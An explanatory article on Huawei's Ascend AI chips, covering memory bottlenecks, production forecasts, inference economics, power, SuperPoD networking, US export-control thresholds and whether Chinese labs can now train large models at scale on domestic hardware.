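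Huawei is using the 950PR to get around the shortage. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses cheaper, slower memory, which limits it to 1.6 terabytes per second. Huawei sells the 950PR, which makes up half of its output this year, for processing prompts, but it may also be useful for pre-training. In both tasks, the chip handles many tokens at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on the 910B, which also has 1.6 terabytes per second, though memory would limit the 950PR more because it computes faster.

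The forecasts diverge widely after 2026. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in ten times that much memory would raise the total to 11 million, but Epoch AI calls that scenario implausible. If Chinese memory factories expand optimistically, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. Even a tenth of that would be enough for several simultaneous runs the size of Grok 4's, although frontier runs will probably be much larger by then.

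### Inference, power and networks

An Ascend that is training a model can't serve users. Chi and Xu report that DeepSeek's inference software earned about 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour from one Ascend card at off-peak prices. A 100-day run on 10,200 950DTs uses 24.5 million chip-hours, which would bring in about $430 million at that rate. The profit given up is smaller, because serving users has its own expenses and DeepSeek may not have enough customers to use that much capacity. But Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000, which a card earning $17.60 an hour would recover in seven weeks, so an owner with unmet demand has a strong reason to postpone training.

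DeepSeek does seem to have such demand. It told users that V4-Pro's price depends on how fast Huawei can supply 950 systems, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Week the Race Happened* (2026). The shortage also affects training. When MiniMax released M4 in December, its founder, Yan Junjie, gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

Electricity looks like a smaller problem. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 700 watts, so the 221,000 chips in the scaling table would draw about 155 megawatts. Cooling, networks and host computers might double that. Nvidia B200s would need roughly half the power for the same computation at equal MFU. But developers already build gigawatt data centres, and Epoch AI estimates that building one takes about two years.

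Huawei could gain the most by improving the network. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, connects 8,192 chips, as many as the Pangu Ultra cluster had. Each chip can send about 1 terabyte per second, compared with 25 gigabytes per second over the links between servers in the Pangu Ultra cluster.

Not every pair of chips can communicate at that speed, though. According to Epoch AI, the SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods through another switch layer. Distant chips share the upper links, which can become congested. An Nvidia rack is much smaller than a SuperPoD, but all 72 of its GPUs can send at full speed simultaneously. Huawei hasn't published the bandwidth between the two halves of a SuperPoD, which would show how serious the congestion can get. Running 510,000 950DTs would take 62 SuperPoDs, with even slower links between them.

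### What export rules allow

Since January 2026 the US government has reviewed licence applications for some chips case by case, according to Forkast. To qualify, a chip must have less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a total processing performance below 21,000. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so its total is 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 and it could qualify. The B200 exceeds the limit, at 2,250 × 16 = 36,000.

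Sellers also have to meet six conditions, including independent laboratory tests and caps on shipments. The rules have not brought Nvidia back into the market. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's share in China has dropped to zero.

The controls push developers towards Ascend but also restrict its supply. If the US government relaxed only the rules on chips, some of these developers would probably return to Nvidia.

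### Is Ascend training now a matter of volume?

Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a technology research institute in Beijing, told Chi and Xu that recent projects show developers can now train Chinese models on Chinese chips at scale. On this view, the engineering problem is largely solved and more chips will mean more training. Pangu Ultra matched the training compute of China's largest disclosed runs, China Telecom trained on clusters of similar size, and within a month the Shenzhen team adapted a model it had not designed.

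Other observers still see a technical barrier. In June 2026 Feng wrote that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were struggling with training, which he described as much more complex. Epoch AI considers CANN years behind CUDA. It cites DeepSeek's failure with R2 and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

Choosing Nvidia over Ascend is weaker evidence that Ascend chips are unreliable than it seems. The H800 is so much faster than the 910B that a lab with access to both would choose it even if Ascend chips never failed. The failure of R2 is better evidence, but it happened in 2025 with an earlier generation of software.

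The best examples in the case for volume come from Huawei and partners that worked closely with it, and none has published a full record of interruptions. LongCat-2.0 is the only example with tens of thousands of chips, and it may not have used Ascend.

Better software and more chips can also partly substitute for each other. If better software doubled the useful speed of each chip, the same run would need half as many chips, which would help a company waiting for deliveries as much as doubling its order.

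Epoch AI describes how Chinese labs could help Huawei improve its software and chips. The labs are short of compute, so they optimise close to the hardware. Their work exposes faults in CANN, and Huawei uses what it learns to improve the software and the next chip. The 950 already supports the programming model that CUDA uses, which should make code written for Nvidia easier to move. Epoch AI thinks this process has only just begun and doesn't expect Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.
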